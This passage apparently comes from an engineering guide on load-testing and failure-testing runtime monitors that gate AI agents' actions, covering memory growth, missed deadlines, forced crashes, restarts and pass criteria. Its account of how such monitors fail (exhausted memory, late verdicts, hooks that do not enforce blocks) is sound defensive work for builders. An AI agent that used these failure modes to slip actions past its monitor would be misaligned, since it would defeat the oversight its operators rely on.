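A straight line through these points has a slope of 200 bytes per identifier and starts at 120 MB, the memory the monitor needs before it stores anything. The earlier formula for how long a budget lasts uses this slope.

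The slope is meaningful only if memory really grows in a straight line. To check this, the tester can compare the increases between successive doublings. If M(n) is the memory at n identifiers, the growth exponent p is:

p = log₂ ( (M(4n) − M(2n)) ÷ (M(2n) − M(n)) )

For the first three rows, p = log₂(40 ÷ 20) = 1, which means linear growth. A rule that stores every possible pair gives a p near 2 if the tester increases both kinds of object together. Monitors often enlarge their tables in big steps, so a reliable result takes more than four measurements. If the monitor stores identifiers in full, the tester should repeat the test with the longest identifiers the agent's tools accept.

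Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the Resource Consumption of Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that a linear model worked well for much of Bro. They separately measured 13 of its analysers, components that each examine one type of traffic. Adding up the measurements gave a prediction of 465 MB, and Bro used 461 MB when all 13 ran together. For a day of traffic from the Munich network, they predicted the number of established connections in memory with an average error of 5%. The builder of an agent monitor can probably measure each rule's memory use separately and add up the results, unless the rules share records.

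They also tested whether they could predict Bro's memory use from a sample of the traffic. If memory is proportional to the number of connections, Bro should need 31 times as much for the full traffic as for one connection in 31. In its basic configuration, it needed 30.7 times as much. With all the analysers running, it needed only 9.3 times as much, because two of them store state for whole sessions, which can include many connections. Multiplying the sample's memory use by 31 would then have predicted more than three times the memory Bro actually needed.

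That error is safe, but a rule about pairs can produce an underestimate. A sample of one in 31 collections and one in 31 iterators contains only about one in 961 of the possible pairs, so multiplying the sample's memory use by 31 would give a figure 31 times too low.

Recordings of ordinary activity can also lack the events that cause trouble. Dreger and colleagues based their predictions on 20 minutes of traffic that contained few SSH or Telnet connections, which people use to log in to other computers. Later traffic included sudden surges of these connections, probably from attempts to guess passwords, and the model had too little data to predict the load. Testers should therefore deliberately create floods of each type of object.

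The next test checks how the monitor deletes records. The tester runs the same sequence of events twice, letting each object end soon after it is created in the first run and keeping all of them alive in the second. Memory should level off in the first run. In the second, garbage collection can't remove the records because the objects are still alive, so memory will grow until a quota stops it. The peak shows whether the quota is low enough for the state budget. The tester then ends all the objects, sends some ordinary events to trigger any delayed clean-up, and checks that memory falls again.

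To test the time per check, the tester fills the monitor to its planned maximum and sends the event that affects the most records. For UNSAFEITER, this event is an update to a collection with as many live iterators as the quota allows. If none of 3,000 such checks misses the deadline, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would miss it under the same conditions, because the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

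It is acceptable for a network monitor to fall behind now and then. Dreger and colleagues suggest targets such as a processor load below 90% in 95% of measurements. For an agent monitor, the other 5% could come when the agent is creating the most objects.

The test should continue after the slow event. In one run, Bro lost its first packets six seconds after the traffic that had overloaded it, because a buffer had absorbed the delay until then. Actions waiting behind a slow check can also miss their deadlines, even if each would take little time by itself. Bursts matter as well as average rates. According to Falco's advice, keeping up often becomes harder above 3,000 events per second per processor, but this depends on the type of events and how suddenly they arrive.

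### Forcing the limit and the restart

A builder should trigger each kind of failure separately, because different settings may apply to them:

- The monitor reaches its memory limit.
- Its answer arrives after the deadline.
- The operating system ends the monitor's process.
- The monitor returns an answer that the hook cannot read.
- The disk that holds the log is full.
- The hook itself cannot start.

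During each failure, the tester proposes an action that the rule permits, one that it forbids and one from the emergency list. The tester then checks whether each action took effect, for example whether a test account received money. The monitor's log is weaker evidence, since a hook might not enforce a decision to block.

A small state budget lets a test reach the memory limit quickly. At 200 bytes per record, 64 MB fills after about 320,000 objects. The tester should also run the test once at full size, because a large monitor can fail differently. If its data outgrow physical memory, the operating system moves some to disk. The monitor then becomes very slow instead of crashing, and the first sign of trouble is a missed deadline.

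Some monitors have built-in tests. Falco's older configuration file includes a setting that simulates lost events. Prempti has a health command that sends an artificial event through the whole system. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, the command should report that the event was allowed. That result confirms that the system responds, but not that it can still block anything, so a regular health check should also include an artificial event that the monitor must reject.

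In the restart test, the tester grants some approvals, revokes others and leaves one payment unfinished, then ends the monitor's process and starts it again while events keep arriving at the highest expected rate. A second copy of the monitor processes the same events without interruption. If their verdicts differ, the restarted monitor has lost or misinterpreted some information.

For a small rule, a program can test restarts exhaustively. AgenticRV's developer compared a monitor with an independent program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, drawn from six event types, and found no differences. Inserting one restart per test, at each point between two events, would give 4,356 test cases, few enough to run after every change to the software. Such short sequences do not reach the end of a long time window, so separate tests are needed just before and just after each window expires.

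### Pass criteria

The following values are a starting point for a monitor with a 100-millisecond deadline. They should be stricter if a single violation could do serious damage.

| Test | The monitor passes if |
|---|---|
| Memory growth | p is between 0.9 and 1.1 for rules about single objects, and at the highest permitted rate, the budget lasts twice as long as the longest period between clean-ups |
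| Live objects | it uses at most 80% of its budget with every quota full, and returns to within 10% of its starting memory within ten minutes after the objects end |
| Slowest event | none of 3,000 worst-case checks takes longer than 100 milliseconds |
| Forced limit | none of 300 forbidden actions takes effect in any type of failure, and all emergency actions still work |
| Restart under load | it is ready within 60 seconds, and its verdicts differ from those of the uninterrupted copy only in false alarms that the builder has accepted |

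The monitor from the earlier estimates would fail the first test if it cleaned up only once a day. At 500 new identifiers per second, its 8 GB of memory would fill in 22 hours, but the test requires it to last 48. To pass, the builder could limit the agent to about 230 new identifiers per second, shrink the records from 200 to 92 bytes, or increase the memory to 17.3 GB.

The monitor would also have no margin in the test of the slowest event, since updating a collection with 100,000 iterators takes the full 100 milliseconds. A quota of 50,000 live iterators per collection would halve that time.
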